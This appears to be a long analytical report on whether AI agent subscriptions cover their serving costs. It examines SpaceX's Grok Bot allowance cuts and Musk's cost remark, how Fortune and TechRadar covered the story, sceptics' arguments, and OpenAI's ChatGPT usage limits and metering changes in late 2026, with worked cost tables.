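SpaceX's "Super Intelligence" division, which runs Grok Bot, had just reported a profit when Musk made his remark. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the division's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. A year earlier it had been $813 million. The division made an operating profit of $431 million, and would have made about $1.6 billion without a one-off stock expense of $1.2 billion from the purchase of Cursor.

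Readers can infer very little about Grok Bot from these results, because the division also contains the social network X, Cursor and a large business that rents computing capacity to other AI developers. SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic in May and to Google in June. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), these cloud contracts supplied $1.6 billion of the division's second-quarter revenue, leaving a little under $1 billion from everything else. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that almost all the growth in that quarter came from renting out chips, and that the division still lost $1.26 billion. The third-quarter jump also came largely from renting.

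Grok Bot's own sales were small by comparison. At current prices, 800,000 subscribers would pay $24 million a month if they all had the $30 plan, and $160 million if they all had the $200 plan. Even the higher figure would be $480 million a quarter, about 6% of the division's revenue. The true share for the third quarter must have been lower, since Grok Bot launched halfway through it and had half as many users in September. A loss on Grok Bot could easily go unnoticed in the division's total.

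SpaceX also spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings for AI during the quarter, more than twice the division's revenue and 84% of the whole company's capital spending. Under normal accounting, a company spreads the cost of such spending over the years in which it expects to use the assets, so the division could report a profit while spending far more than it took in. The equipment will serve rental customers as well as SpaceX's own models, so the $16.4 billion does not measure Grok Bot's costs, just as the $431 million does not measure its profit.

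### A cash loss or lost rent

Musk's sentence could mean that Grok Bot cost more to run than its subscribers paid. It could also mean that Grok Bot covered its running costs but brought in less than its opportunity cost, the amount SpaceX could have earned by renting out the same chips.

The rental business made the second kind of cost unusually high. Musk told analysts about being "hounded relentlessly" by companies looking for computing capacity, and said they were renewing their contracts at higher prices per watt. He thought it "not impossible" that in 2027 new equipment would pay for itself within six months.

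A six-month payback would be hard for any subscription to match. Suppose a machine costs $30,000 and running it, including wear, costs $1,000 a month (both figures are invented). To earn back its price in six months before running costs, it has to rent for $5,000 a month, which leaves $4,000 after those costs. The table compares this with using the machine for Grok Bot subscribers who each pay $30.

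| Subscribers served by one machine | Monthly revenue | Profit after running costs | Compared with renting it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $600 | −$400 | −$4,400 |
| 100 | $3,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| 200 | $6,000 | $5,000 | +$1,000 |

With 20 subscribers per machine, Grok Bot loses money. With 100, it makes a profit, but SpaceX would earn twice as much by renting the machine to Anthropic. If those 100 people use their whole allowance and SpaceX halves it, the machine can serve 200, and Grok Bot becomes a better use of it than renting. A cut of the size users described could therefore be a response to either problem.

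The comparison depends heavily on the rent. If the machine took two years to pay for itself, it would bring in only $1,250 a month, and SpaceX would earn more from 100 Grok Bot subscribers than from renting the machine out.

Actual rents were rising quickly. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* put Anthropic's original agreement at $15 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a month, and described the capacity as dormant until then. By December, Anthropic was due to pay about $3.1 billion a month, and Google was paying roughly $800 million, according to a New York Times article of 23 November cited in Faisal's *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026). Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX in total, according to Anthropic filings cited in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

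On the October call, Musk said SpaceX aimed to split its compute "50-50" between its own AI products and rental, and that Grok Bot "may end up being what uses most of our Super Intelligence compute". As a rough estimate, if the rented half brings in $3.9 billion a month, SpaceX's own half could in principle bring in as much. If Grok Bot used half of SpaceX's share, it would occupy machines that could rent for $1.95 billion a month. Matching that would take 65 million subscribers at $30 a month, or almost 10 million at $200, compared with the 800,000 it had in October.

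This calculation makes favorable assumptions about the rental business. SpaceX might not find tenants for all its machines at today's rates, and the contracts have a short exit clause, as Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*. SpaceX's largest tenants are also its competitors, so it has good reason to keep its own product, even one that earns less for a while. Still, at these rents Grok Bot would have to earn far more, or use far less capacity than Musk imagined in October.

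Musk's later comments show that he thinks about chips this way. According to the New York Times article, which cited three people familiar with the matter, he told staff that the money each chip earns matters most. He warned that AI companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he also told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offense. Someone who judges products by their earnings per chip could well count lost rent as part of "the cost of serving".

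The plain reading of Musk's statement still suggests a cash loss, because he compared Grok Bot's cost with its revenue and did not mention rent. Gerard assumes this reading and argues that SpaceX had been subsidizing tokens to attract users. That is plausible for a new product whose customers were using it more each week, but Gerard has no figures for Grok Bot either.

### What SpaceX has not disclosed

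To settle the question, an outsider would need to know what Grok Bot costs to run, what it earns and what share of the company's chips it uses. SpaceX has published none of these figures, nor the number of subscribers on each plan. When a subscription also covers Cursor and the Grok chatbot, the company has to decide how much of the price to credit to the agent. The size of the weekly allowance before and after the cuts is also unknown.

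The list price of SpaceX's models is a rough substitute for its own costs. 송 gives the developer price of Grok 4.6 as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At this rate, the everyday tasks that Koc and colleagues tested would cost between $0.43 and $1.06 each without caching, depending on the harness. A $30 subscription would then pay for between 28 and 70 tasks a month. Caching would raise that number, and SpaceX's own cost is presumably below its list price.

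On these figures, someone who gave Grok Bot one everyday task a day would probably not cost SpaceX more than $30 a month, but someone who had several Bots working in parallel, or routines that ran every hour, could easily cost more than that. SpaceX had advertised Grok Bot for this heavier use, and the businesses that Shotwell singled out as its fastest-growing customers are the most likely to use it that way. The estimate assumes that Grok Bot runs on Grok 4.6 and needs about as many tokens as the agents in the experiment, but SpaceX has not confirmed either assumption.

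### Grok Bot after 1 November

After the cuts, SpaceX kept all three Grok Bot plans at their 2 November prices through late November. Subscribers who ran out of usage could buy a top-up.

The company still described its allowances only in relation to one another. Gerard had complained on 4 November that the company offered 15 times the usage on the $100 plan without saying 15 times what. The baseline is the $8 Plus plan, but customers still do not know how much usage they are buying, because SpaceX can halve the allowance on every plan without changing the multiples.

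Top-ups change the economics more than a new monthly price would. Subscribers who buy extra use pay for at least part of what they consume, so SpaceX's revenue from its heaviest customers can rise with its costs. For these customers, Grok Bot had become part subscription and part metered service, much like what GitHub had introduced for Copilot in June.

In mid-November, SpaceX also laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Grok Imagine draws on the same subscriptions as Grok Bot, and generating video takes a lot of computing.

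It is unknown whether the cuts drove customers away. Shotwell's figure of 800,000 weekly users and Similarweb's figure of 600,000 daily users both date from before 31 October. Even a fall in those numbers would be hard to interpret, because some of the customers most likely to leave had been using their whole allowance every week, and SpaceX could be better off without them.

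## How Fortune and TechRadar connected the stories

Grok Bot's subscribers were complaining about one company's allowance, but within two days reporters were asking whether any company could afford to sell a personal agent by subscription. TechRadar, a consumer technology site, covered the cuts on 2 November, and one of its headlines also mentioned ChatGPT users who were angry with OpenAI. Fortune published two articles less than an hour apart on the afternoon of 3 November. The first, by Osmonbekov, was mainly about SpaceX, and in the second Emily Forlini asked whether the whole push for personal agents was "dead on arrival".

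The question had already come up in May, when Anthropic announced that subscribers could again use outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, but with a separate monthly credit for them. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described this as a sign that "all-you-can-eat" subscriptions might not survive agents, since software can use up computing power far faster than a person can. In the column that Ghedin republished, Gerard also cites a Telegraph report of 2 November about AI firms rationing use as their losses grew. Fortune added a remark by an OpenAI executive about the company's own agent.

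### TechRadar and the "end of an era"

In TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were 'unsustainably high'*, Alex Blake wrote that Musk had "intentionally limited users' AI agent allowances" because of the cost. SpaceX almost certainly did cut the allowances, but Musk had mentioned only cost and revenue, so the headline attributes Blake's inference to him. International Business Times UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) more cautiously reported that Musk had not clarified whether the problem was in the limits, the accounting or the display.

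Blake's article had more than one headline. One ended with users calling the cuts a "rug pull", an accusation that TechSpot also attributed to Grok Bot's customers. Another, which appeared in search results, mentioned ChatGPT users calling OpenAI's limits the "end of an era". It is not known who used that phrase or which limits they meant.

There are three main candidates for the target. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had restored a five-hour limit for Plus subscribers on 25 August, but that was no longer new by November. In September OpenAI announced a smaller allowance for some $200 subscribers, but it canceled that cut in late October. The most likely target is therefore OpenAI's plan to merge the separate allowances for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. That plan was causing anger at the time, and Eric Hal Schwartz wrote a TechRadar column about it on 3 November, titled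 *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*.

If that is what the ChatGPT users meant, they were objecting to a change due in December, whereas Grok Bot's subscribers had already lost part of an allowance in the middle of a week they had paid for. OpenAI expected that most ChatGPT subscribers would not have to wait for a reset more often than before, though Schwartz suspected that many would be unhappy anyway. The company still had not disclosed the size of the new allowance on 25 November, according to Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell in early November whether the merger would give subscribers more or less.

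The combined story was also not about Dots. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 30 October that OpenAI was doubling usage limits on all its Pro plans and would keep offering extended limits for Dots. When TechRadar compared the two companies three days later, SpaceX had just cut its agent's allowance, while OpenAI had just raised limits on the only individual plans that included Dots.

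### Osmonbekov on Grok Bot's growth

Osmonbekov's article for Fortune appeared at 2:03 p.m. Eastern time on 3 November. She set Musk's boast about Grok Bot's growth beside his remark about its cost. She wrote that heavier use "could" cost SpaceX, and argued that when people use the agent more often, they raise the company's costs "without necessarily paying more". Both qualifiers are fair, since some heavy users do move to a bigger plan.

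She quotes Musk accurately in the article, but Fortune's headline changed his "was" to "are". The present tense implies that the agent still cost too much after the cuts, which Musk had not said.

Osmonbekov cited Meta to show that the problem went beyond SpaceX. Muse had attracted 10 million users by October, when Zuckerberg told analysts about its cost. He expected Meta to use computing ten times as efficiently within a year.

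Osmonbekov calls this "a similar problem", but it is only partly similar because most people use Muse for free. Zuckerberg's comment is good evidence that personal agents are expensive to run for millions of people, but weak evidence about whether a subscription of $20 or $100 a month covers the expense of serving one subscriber.

### Forlini's "dead on arrival"

Forlini's article followed 58 minutes later. Its headline pairs Musk's statement that Grok Bot's costs "are" unsustainably high with one in which OpenAI "admits" that Dots are compute heavy, then raises the question of whether personal agents in general have a future.

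In the article itself, Forlini mostly asks whether there is enough computing capacity. She writes that Muse's success had convinced the industry that agents were the next step, but that it was unclear whether companies could get the computing power to run them as soon as they planned. As evidence, she cites Musk's remark, which she takes to suggest that SpaceX was throttling Grok Bot. She also cites Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, who described Dots as "on the compute heavy side" at a small dinner with reporters in New York on 2 November.

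Fry had ambitious plans for the product. People were already using dots to answer email and to find and book tickets, and features such as "background mode" were meant to make the agent always available. Forlini pointed to each dot's cloud computer and to the price of the Pro plan, "a whopping $100 per month".

Forlini concluded that OpenAI would need a breakthrough in efficiency to bring Dots to a mass public. Fry expected one and thought costs would fall rapidly even as the models improved. Forlini had doubts because more powerful agents that never stop running also use more computing power, and she wondered whether OpenAI would ever "catch up with itself". She did report one step toward efficiency, OpenAI's announcement the same day that it would send some of Dots' tasks to a smaller model.

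The rest of her argument concerns the supply of computing power. Opposition to data centers had spread across the United States and both parties, and she warned that it could slow permits or stop projects. OpenAI had started calling its data centers "compute campuses" that week and promised to reduce the strain on local electricity grids. The company also depended largely on Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic used four types. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, would not reach large-scale production until 2027.

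These constraints are real, but they take years to affect computing capacity. A data center denied a permit in November 2026 would not have been running agents that month even if the permit had been granted. Local opposition therefore cannot explain why SpaceX cut its allowances, though it may keep capacity scarce and expensive for longer. Scarcity would also raise the opportunity cost of every subscription.

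Fortune's wording makes the two executives' statements look more alike than they were. The headline and Forlini's text both put Musk's remark in the present tense, and her link for it goes to SpaceX's August launch announcement instead of his post. "Admits" is also too strong for what Fry said. Altman had already called Dots compute-intensive in September, and Fry repeated the point in milder words.

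The headline shortened his milder phrase, "on the compute heavy side", to "compute heavy". A month later, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) quoted him as calling the agent's capabilities "compute-heavy".

Muse had 10 million users within about six weeks, and Grok Bot had 800,000 paying users, so "dead on arrival" is an odd description of these agents. If anything was going to kill them, it was the cost of serving so many users.

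### Heavy use of computing and loss of money

Musk compared a cost with revenue, while Fry described only how much computing Dots needs, which is not enough to tell whether OpenAI loses money on the agent.

| Product | Monthly price | Cost to serve one subscriber | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $20 | $5 | $15 profit |
| Agent on an expensive plan | $100 | $60 | $40 profit |
| The same agent on a cheap plan | $20 | $60 | $40 loss |
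| The cheap plan after costs fall by three-quarters | $20 | $15 | $5 profit |

The agent costs twelve times as much to serve as the chatbot, but at $100 it earns more. It loses money only if the company offers it for $20 without lowering the cost of serving it. Fry's remark and the $100 price do not show whether the product is profitable, since OpenAI lost money on ChatGPT Pro in early 2025 even at $200.

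The cost estimates for everyday tasks with GPT-6 Astra are consistent with either result. A $100 subscription covers about three tasks a day if OpenAI's cost equals the list price, and nearly 20 a day if its margin is 85%. A Pro subscription also pays for Codex and ChatGPT, which leaves less for the agent. Whether the average subscriber is profitable depends on how much they use and what that use costs OpenAI, and Fry discussed neither.

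Musk is therefore the only person in the three articles who compares what his company's agent cost with what it earned, and even he may have been referring to the rent SpaceX could have charged for its chips. Zuckerberg and Fry confirm that agents are expensive to run, which nobody disputed, but the evidence that subscriptions don't cover the expense comes from one product.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances show

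Forlini tried to fill this gap with figures for whole companies. The largest was $895.4 billion, the total of Anthropic's purchase agreements, almost all of them for computing and infrastructure. It comes from an amendment filed that week to Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something later, so Anthropic had not yet spent this money. Spread evenly, the purchases would average about $90 billion a year over ten years, or about $179 billion a year over five. The computing is for everything Anthropic does, including training new models and serving businesses that pay by the token. To raise $895.4 billion from $20 monthly subscriptions alone, Anthropic would need 373 million people to subscribe for ten years. Nobody would sign such contracts on the basis of consumer plans,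 so the total better reflects Anthropic's hopes for its business customers.

Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which would be about 13% of the $895.4 billion if that total includes all of it. Forlini cites the commitments as a sign of how hard it is for AI companies to get enough computing power. SpaceX earns income from the same demand.

Forlini also points out that Anthropic's S-1 listed being unable to secure more computing power as a major risk. This supports her argument about scarcity, although an S-1 is supposed to warn investors of anything that could seriously harm the business. She had less evidence about OpenAI, which had not filed an S-1, but her unnamed sources thought it "almost certainly" faced similar difficulties.

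Neither Forlini nor Gerard gives Anthropic's gross margin on subscriptions when discussing the filing, though that would be the most useful figure. Gerard looks at the company's third-quarter results, in which revenue rose but operating expenses increased sharply. Such expenses normally include research and salaries, which Anthropic would have to pay even if every subscriber left. They can make a company unprofitable even when each of its subscriptions makes money.

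Gerard also argues that what he calls "tokenmaxxing" inflated Anthropic's second quarter. Employees at large companies competed to use as much AI as possible, to make their executives look committed to the technology, until the bills became too high. These customers paid by the token, so this is the opposite of Grok Bot's problem, but it shows how quickly demand can fall when customers pay for what they use.

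Forlini's December article cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, a larger shortfall than it had planned. In November she had written that OpenAI's latest funding round raised $11 billion against a target of $30 billion. At the projected rate, $11 billion would last about three months. By December, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, although it had already lowered the target and its valuation.

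Dots can account for very little of OpenAI's cash burn for the year. Suppose that a million people used the agent from its launch until the end of the year, and that OpenAI lost $100 a month on each of them. Both figures are invented, and the loss per person is deliberately high. The total would be $300 million, less than 1% of the year's cash burn. The company's total therefore wouldn't show whether Dots made or lost money.

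OpenAI probably spends most of the cash on things other than serving customers. Delivering all its products cost $7.5 billion in 2025. Even if that tripled in 2026, it would be $22.5 billion, half the projected burn, before counting any revenue from those products. The rest of the burn would have to come from other spending, such as research, equipment and training new models.

The company's finances also matter because a business that can raise money easily can sell an agent below cost for years while it waits for computing to get cheaper. One that burns $45 billion a year and misses its funding targets has less time. The figures don't show whether OpenAI subsidizes Dots, but they suggest that it could not subsidize a very popular agent for long.

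### The sceptics' case

Gerard argues that AI companies sold chatbots below cost to attract customers, hoping that the technology would become cheap enough to make those customers profitable. Instead, he says, the technology's improvement leveled off almost immediately, and companies then used hundreds or thousands of times as many tokens per query to get slightly better results. In his view, Grok Bot's users were now getting smaller allowances because the companies' plan had failed.

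He is right that agents use far more tokens than chatbots, but they do a different job. The agent that Bai and colleagues tested used the extra tokens to attempt software repairs itself, not to give a slightly better answer to the same question.

The claim that progress has leveled off is wrong. In November OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models, which it says do better on demanding tasks while writing fewer tokens. Personal agents also do not always need the strongest model. GPT-6 Astra and the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol have close pass rates on everyday tasks.

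Gerard also argues that customers' bills keep rising even though tokens are getting cheaper. This can happen when usage grows faster than prices fall. If the price of a token halves and a customer uses four times as many, the bill doubles. Under a flat rate the company has to cover such an increase itself, so Gerard has identified a real weakness of subscriptions.

Zitron made a broader case in April, before any of the three agents had launched. He asked readers to imagine that Uber sold 100 rides a month for $20, each up to 100 miles long, while gas cost $150 a gallon and Uber paid for it. If Uber then started charging riders for the gas, a ten-mile trip would cost $26. Zitron considers this a fairly accurate picture of what happened to GitHub Copilot's customers when GitHub began counting tokens.

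The comparison depends on the price of gas. At $26 a trip, Uber would lose money on anyone who took one ten-mile ride a month. But if AI companies' own costs are 15% of list price, the equivalent trip costs $3.90, and a subscriber can take five before Uber loses money. A subscriber who takes all 100 would still cost Uber $390. Zitron's example is a good argument against offering 100 rides for $20, but a company that knows its costs could offer fewer rides or rely on most people taking only a few.

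He also argues that flat prices make customers too forgiving. Someone on a subscription who gets a bad result tries again, but Zitron thinks many people would have abandoned AI if they had seen a charge for every failure. This could matter for agents, which fail often and sometimes only after running for a long time. A person who pays $1.10 for each attempt to book a restaurant may soon go back to booking it themselves. If Zitron is right, charging by use would solve the AI companies' cost problem by driving away some of their customers. The end of tokenmaxxing supports this somewhat, though much of that use may never have been worth anything to the businesses paying for it.

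GitHub's switch was especially important to Zitron because Microsoft owns GitHub. He reasoned that if one of the richest companies in the industry could not afford to keep subsidizing AI, no other company could. But Copilot offers models from other developers, including Anthropic, which Microsoft has to pay for. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX run their own models, so they do not have to pay another developer's profit margin. Microsoft may also have been able to afford the subsidy but decided it was no longer worthwhile.

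Zitron said he would be proved right if a leading developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic moved all its subscribers to billing by the token. OpenAI has made only part of that change. From December it measures its shared allowance in tokens, as Keverenge reported, but subscribers still pay a fixed monthly price. Measuring the allowance in tokens gives the company more control over its costs.

### Whether efficiency will catch up

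The companies accept that agents are expensive and expect them to become much cheaper. Whether this will be enough depends on three quantities:

monthly cost of a subscriber = tasks per month × tokens per task × cost per token

Suppose a subscriber gives an agent 50 tasks a month, each task uses 200,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost the company $1. The subscriber uses 10 million tokens a month, which cost the company $10. If the cost per token falls to a tenth, the same use costs $1. But if the agent also becomes useful enough to do 200 tasks a month, and each task grows to 500,000 tokens, the subscriber uses 100 million tokens and the cost returns to $10. Forlini had this race between falling costs and rising use in mind when she asked whether OpenAI could catch up with itself.

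The company has some control over both sides of the race through its choice of models, the frequency of background checks and the size of the allowance. Individuals have only so many emails to answer and trips to book. Businesses have fewer natural limits, because an agent that processes one invoice can process ten thousand. They were also Grok Bot's fastest-growing group of customers.

Zuckerberg's forecast is the easiest of the companies' promises to check because it has a number and a deadline, while Fry gave neither. A tenfold gain by the autumn of 2027 would let Meta serve 100 million Muse users for what 10 million cost it in October 2026, as long as each used the agent no more than before.

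OpenAI was the first to claim success. When it brought Dots to the $20 plan on 2 December, Samir Ahmed, a member of its technical staff, said improvements in "capability and token efficiency" had let the company offer it on cheaper plans. This is stronger evidence than a forecast because OpenAI acted on it. However, the company was also competing with Meta, whose agent most people use for free, so it had a reason to expand Dots even at a loss.

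### Limits and higher tiers as ordinary pricing

Some of the apparent signs of distress in early November were normal practice for subscription businesses. Mobile phone companies have long sold capped data plans and charged more for larger ones. A cap doesn't necessarily mean that a service is losing money, and companies often charge early customers more for a new product.

Forlini noted in December that OpenAI often launches features on its more expensive plans first, as it did with Codex in May 2025. OpenAI told reporters that Pro subscribers were eager early adopters who had helped make Dots more reliable. This is a second possible explanation for the $100 price, which Forlini had treated as a sign of high costs. Both are probably true, since Altman gave both reasons at the launch.

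OpenAI defended its caps in a similar way. When it restored the five-hour limit in August, Thibault Sottiaux, its head of Codex and ChatGPT, said the limit would help the company manage its computing load and keep weekly allowances generous. If many subscribers start long tasks at once, OpenAI needs more machines than it would if they spread the same work over a week. A five-hour limit can therefore save money without reducing the weekly allowance.

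This defense works less well for Grok Bot. A phone company tells customers how many gigabytes they are buying, but Grok Bot's customers had no such figure and apparently no warning of the cuts. Their complaint about a "rug pull" would have been reasonable even if SpaceX had profited from every one of them.

A company might cap usage to spread out demand, encourage upgrades or stop a loss, so calling a cap ordinary doesn't show that the plan behind it makes money. OpenAI's decision to double its Pro limits at the end of October is harder to explain as a response to costs. It could roughly double the cost of serving any subscriber who already used the whole allowance, so the company either thought it could afford that or was willing to lose money to keep its heaviest users.

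## ChatGPT's usage limits, August to December 2026

ChatGPT subscribers spent the autumn of 2026 arguing with OpenAI about limits on three features. Chat is ordinary conversation, and Codex is the company's coding agent. Work carries out longer tasks, such as building a website or a presentation, with a user's files and apps. Work and Codex shared one allowance, while Chat had separate limits. From August to October, OpenAI mainly changed the shared allowance. In November it prepared to count the more demanding kinds of Chat against that allowance too.

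### The return of the five-hour limit

In May, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* estimated that Plus subscribers could send between 15 and 80 messages to GPT-5.5 every five hours. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit after releasing GPT-5.6, leaving only a weekly limit for several weeks. On 24 August, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced that the five-hour limit would return the next day for Plus subscribers using Work and Codex, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*.

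According to Gangwar, Sottiaux's second reason, besides the need to manage computing load, was that Plus has many casual and new users who often exceeded their weekly limit by accident and were then confused. A five-hour limit stops these users from using up the whole week's allowance in one sitting. But a warning would also do this without interrupting anyone's work, so computing load was probably the more important reason.

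According to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, a five-hour window opens with the first message after the previous window has ended, and a subscriber needs some of both the five-hour and weekly allowances left to continue. Sottiaux had said that Pro subscribers might get a five-hour limit within a couple of months, but they still had none in early December.

Subscribers who reach a limit can wait, buy credits or, if they have one, use a reset, which refills the allowance early. OpenAI gave subscribers free resets on 3, 4 and 7 September, after a delay in launching GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also sells resets to some Plus and Pro customers, according to its *How banked Codex resets work*. The heaviest users can therefore pay more than the monthly price, as they can with Grok Bot's top-ups.

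### The canceled cut to the $200 plan

On 29 September, the day it announced Dots, OpenAI emailed subscribers to the $200 Pro plan to say it would reduce their allowance for Work and Codex without changing the price. The cut was due on 29 October, but that day Sottiaux wrote on X that the company had heard customers' "kind feedback" and would not go ahead. He also announced that OpenAI was immediately doubling "all usage limits" on the $100, $200 and $500 Pro plans and on Business Premium.

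Many $200 subscribers got no increase in their usage allowance. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* explains that the plan had two allowances and that the company doubled only the lower one, to match the higher. The $100 and $500 plans got twice as much Work and Codex usage as before, but their weekly message limits for GPT-6 Pro, the strongest model in Chat, did not change.

Plus subscribers still paid $20 for the same allowance, while $100 subscribers now got double their previous allowance at the same price. As McNeal noted, OpenAI has not said how large any of these allowances is.

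### One allowance for Chat, Work and Codex

By 3 November, OpenAI's documentation described a single allowance for Chat, Work and Codex on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. The company was about to combine Chat and Work in one interface. *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work* (Sunil, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told users they would be able to explore an idea and then have ChatGPT carry it out in one place. Codex would remain separate in the desktop app but draw on the same allowance. OpenAI began testing the combined version with a small group of Pro subscribers on 24 November and planned to introduce shared limits more widely in December.

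The shared allowance counts tokens. Chat had counted messages, which have the same flaw as Copilot's premium requests. OpenAI's prices for businesses show how much difference this can make. In its *Codex rate card*, a message to GPT-6 in Chat costs 10 credits, regardless of its length or how much reasoning the model does. GPT-6 Sol, the model behind GPT-6 in Chat, costs 50 credits per million input tokens and 250 per million output tokens when used in Work and Codex. At those rates, a question with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 0.3 credits. A 100,000-token document with a 5,000-token answer costs 6.25 credits, about 21 times as much.

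How quickly subscribers use up their allowance also depends on the model and speed they choose. GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much per token as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much. Fast mode uses up the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate. Ultrafast uses it up at eight times the standard rate and, among the Pro plans, comes only with the $500 one.

Conversations with Instant, the setting for quick everyday answers, do not count toward the shared allowance, and subscribers can continue them after the allowance runs out. Business plans may be an exception. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, and that this may use the customer's reasoning allowance. If OpenAI keeps this rule, some conversations that appear exempt will count.

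### An afternoon of coding

OpenAI estimates that a five-hour window on Plus covers 15 to 160 messages to GPT-6.1 Sol, or 15 to 150 to GPT-6 Sol. If a subscriber codes with GPT-6.1 Sol and then wants to discuss a difficult question in Chat, using GPT-6 Sol at the Medium setting, each large coding task will have used about a fifteenth of the window.

Before the merger, the coding did not reduce the number of Chat messages available. The table shows how many would remain after the merger, assuming that the new allowance is the same size as the old one for Work and Codex and that Chat uses it at the rates in OpenAI's estimates.

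| Large coding messages sent | Allowance left | Short Chat questions left | Demanding Chat questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 150 | 15 |
| 5 | 67% | 100 | 10 |
| 12 | 20% | 30 | 3 |
| 15 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

After 12 coding messages, the subscriber can still ask 30 short questions but can have ChatGPT analyze only about three long documents. After 15, the subscriber can use only Instant until the next window, unless they pay for more. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra allows 5 to 45 messages per window, so five large coding messages would use up the whole allowance.

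Chat has much less effect on coding. Thirty short questions use a fifth of the window, as much as three large coding messages. People who mostly chat would rarely notice the merger, but a user who codes all afternoon could lose advanced chat for the evening.

The real figures could be better than these, because OpenAI may have made the shared allowance larger than the old one for Work and Codex. They could also be worse, because users may reach the weekly limit first.

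### Who would reach the limit sooner

OpenAI told TechCrunch that it did not expect most users to reach their limits more often, but that a small fraction of the heaviest users might reach them sooner. Keverenge makes a stronger claim, that most users will reach their limits less often than they do today. Sunil and TechRadar both report only that most users are not expected to reach them more often.

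OpenAI can easily keep this promise because most subscribers use far less than their limits allow. But 1% of its 50 million paying subscribers is half a million people, so there could be many angry posts on Reddit even if the company's forecast were exactly right.

The admission about heavy users also suggests that the new allowance is smaller than the old ones combined. Suppose Chat used to have 40 units a week, and Work and Codex shared 100. If OpenAI simply added them together, nobody who had stayed within both limits could exceed the new total of 140. But if the new allowance were 110 units, a subscriber who used 35 in Chat and 95 in Codex, or 130 in all, would run out, while someone who used only Codex would gain ten units.

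OpenAI expects some people to run out sooner, probably because the shared allowance is smaller than the two old ones combined, at least on some plans. The switch from counting messages to counting tokens could also explain it, since a few very long messages used little of the old Chat limit but would use a lot of the new one.

Some subscribers ran out of usage under the old limits too. In *Codex Weekly Quota Exhausted on 20x Plan*, a post on OpenAI's forum, D_Anil_Reddy reported using up a week's allowance through what they called normal development work, on a plan with 20 times the usage of Plus. When the limits were separate, a programmer who ran out could still discuss the code with a reasoning model in Chat, but under the shared limit they would have only Instant unless they paid more.

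This loss explains much of the anger. One X user told Sottiaux that OpenAI was "killing" the only feature that made a subscription "sort of valuable". The complaint is reasonable for people who use both Chat and Codex heavily. People who use only one may benefit, since they can put the whole allowance toward it.

### The metering error and the 25% complaint

OpenAI undercounted most subscribers' usage for the first week after it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, which made the effect of the merger harder to judge. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reported that after the correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol than they had the week before. OpenAI did not charge anyone for the difference and gave Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers a one-time reset.

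If the same work now uses 40% more of the allowance, OpenAI had been undercounting Astra by about 29%. The corresponding figure for Sol is 20%. The correction removed extra usage that OpenAI had given by mistake, but subscribers used to the first week's limits experienced it as a cut. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) presented it as bad news for them. Sottiaux pointed out that the new models still gave better results with fewer output tokens than their predecessors.

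A few days later, a Plus subscriber wrote on Reddit that they had used 25% of their five-hour allowance in seven minutes. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, published on 1 December, blamed both the metering correction and the new shared allowance.

The correction can explain only a small part of the 25%. Before it, the same seven minutes of work would still have used about 18% with GPT-6.2 Astra or 20% with GPT-6.2 Sol.

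The shared allowance makes Chat count toward the five-hour limit, but it doesn't by itself make a coding task use more. It matters here only if it had already reached this subscriber's account and they were using advanced chat. It is unclear how many people had the shared allowance by then. TechRadar wrote as if it applied to everyone on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, but in early December OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra still described Chat's limits as separate.

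A large task is enough to explain the complaint without either change. OpenAI estimates that a Plus window may cover as few as five messages to GPT-6 Astra, so one demanding message can use 20% of it. In Fast mode, the same message would use half. The subscriber's experience may therefore have been normal, but someone who pays $20 a month and can send only five large requests before waiting several hours has good reason to feel short-changed.

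### What subscribers can learn from their meters

A report like this one shows that an allowance can disappear quickly, but not how often that happens or whether the allowance has shrunk.

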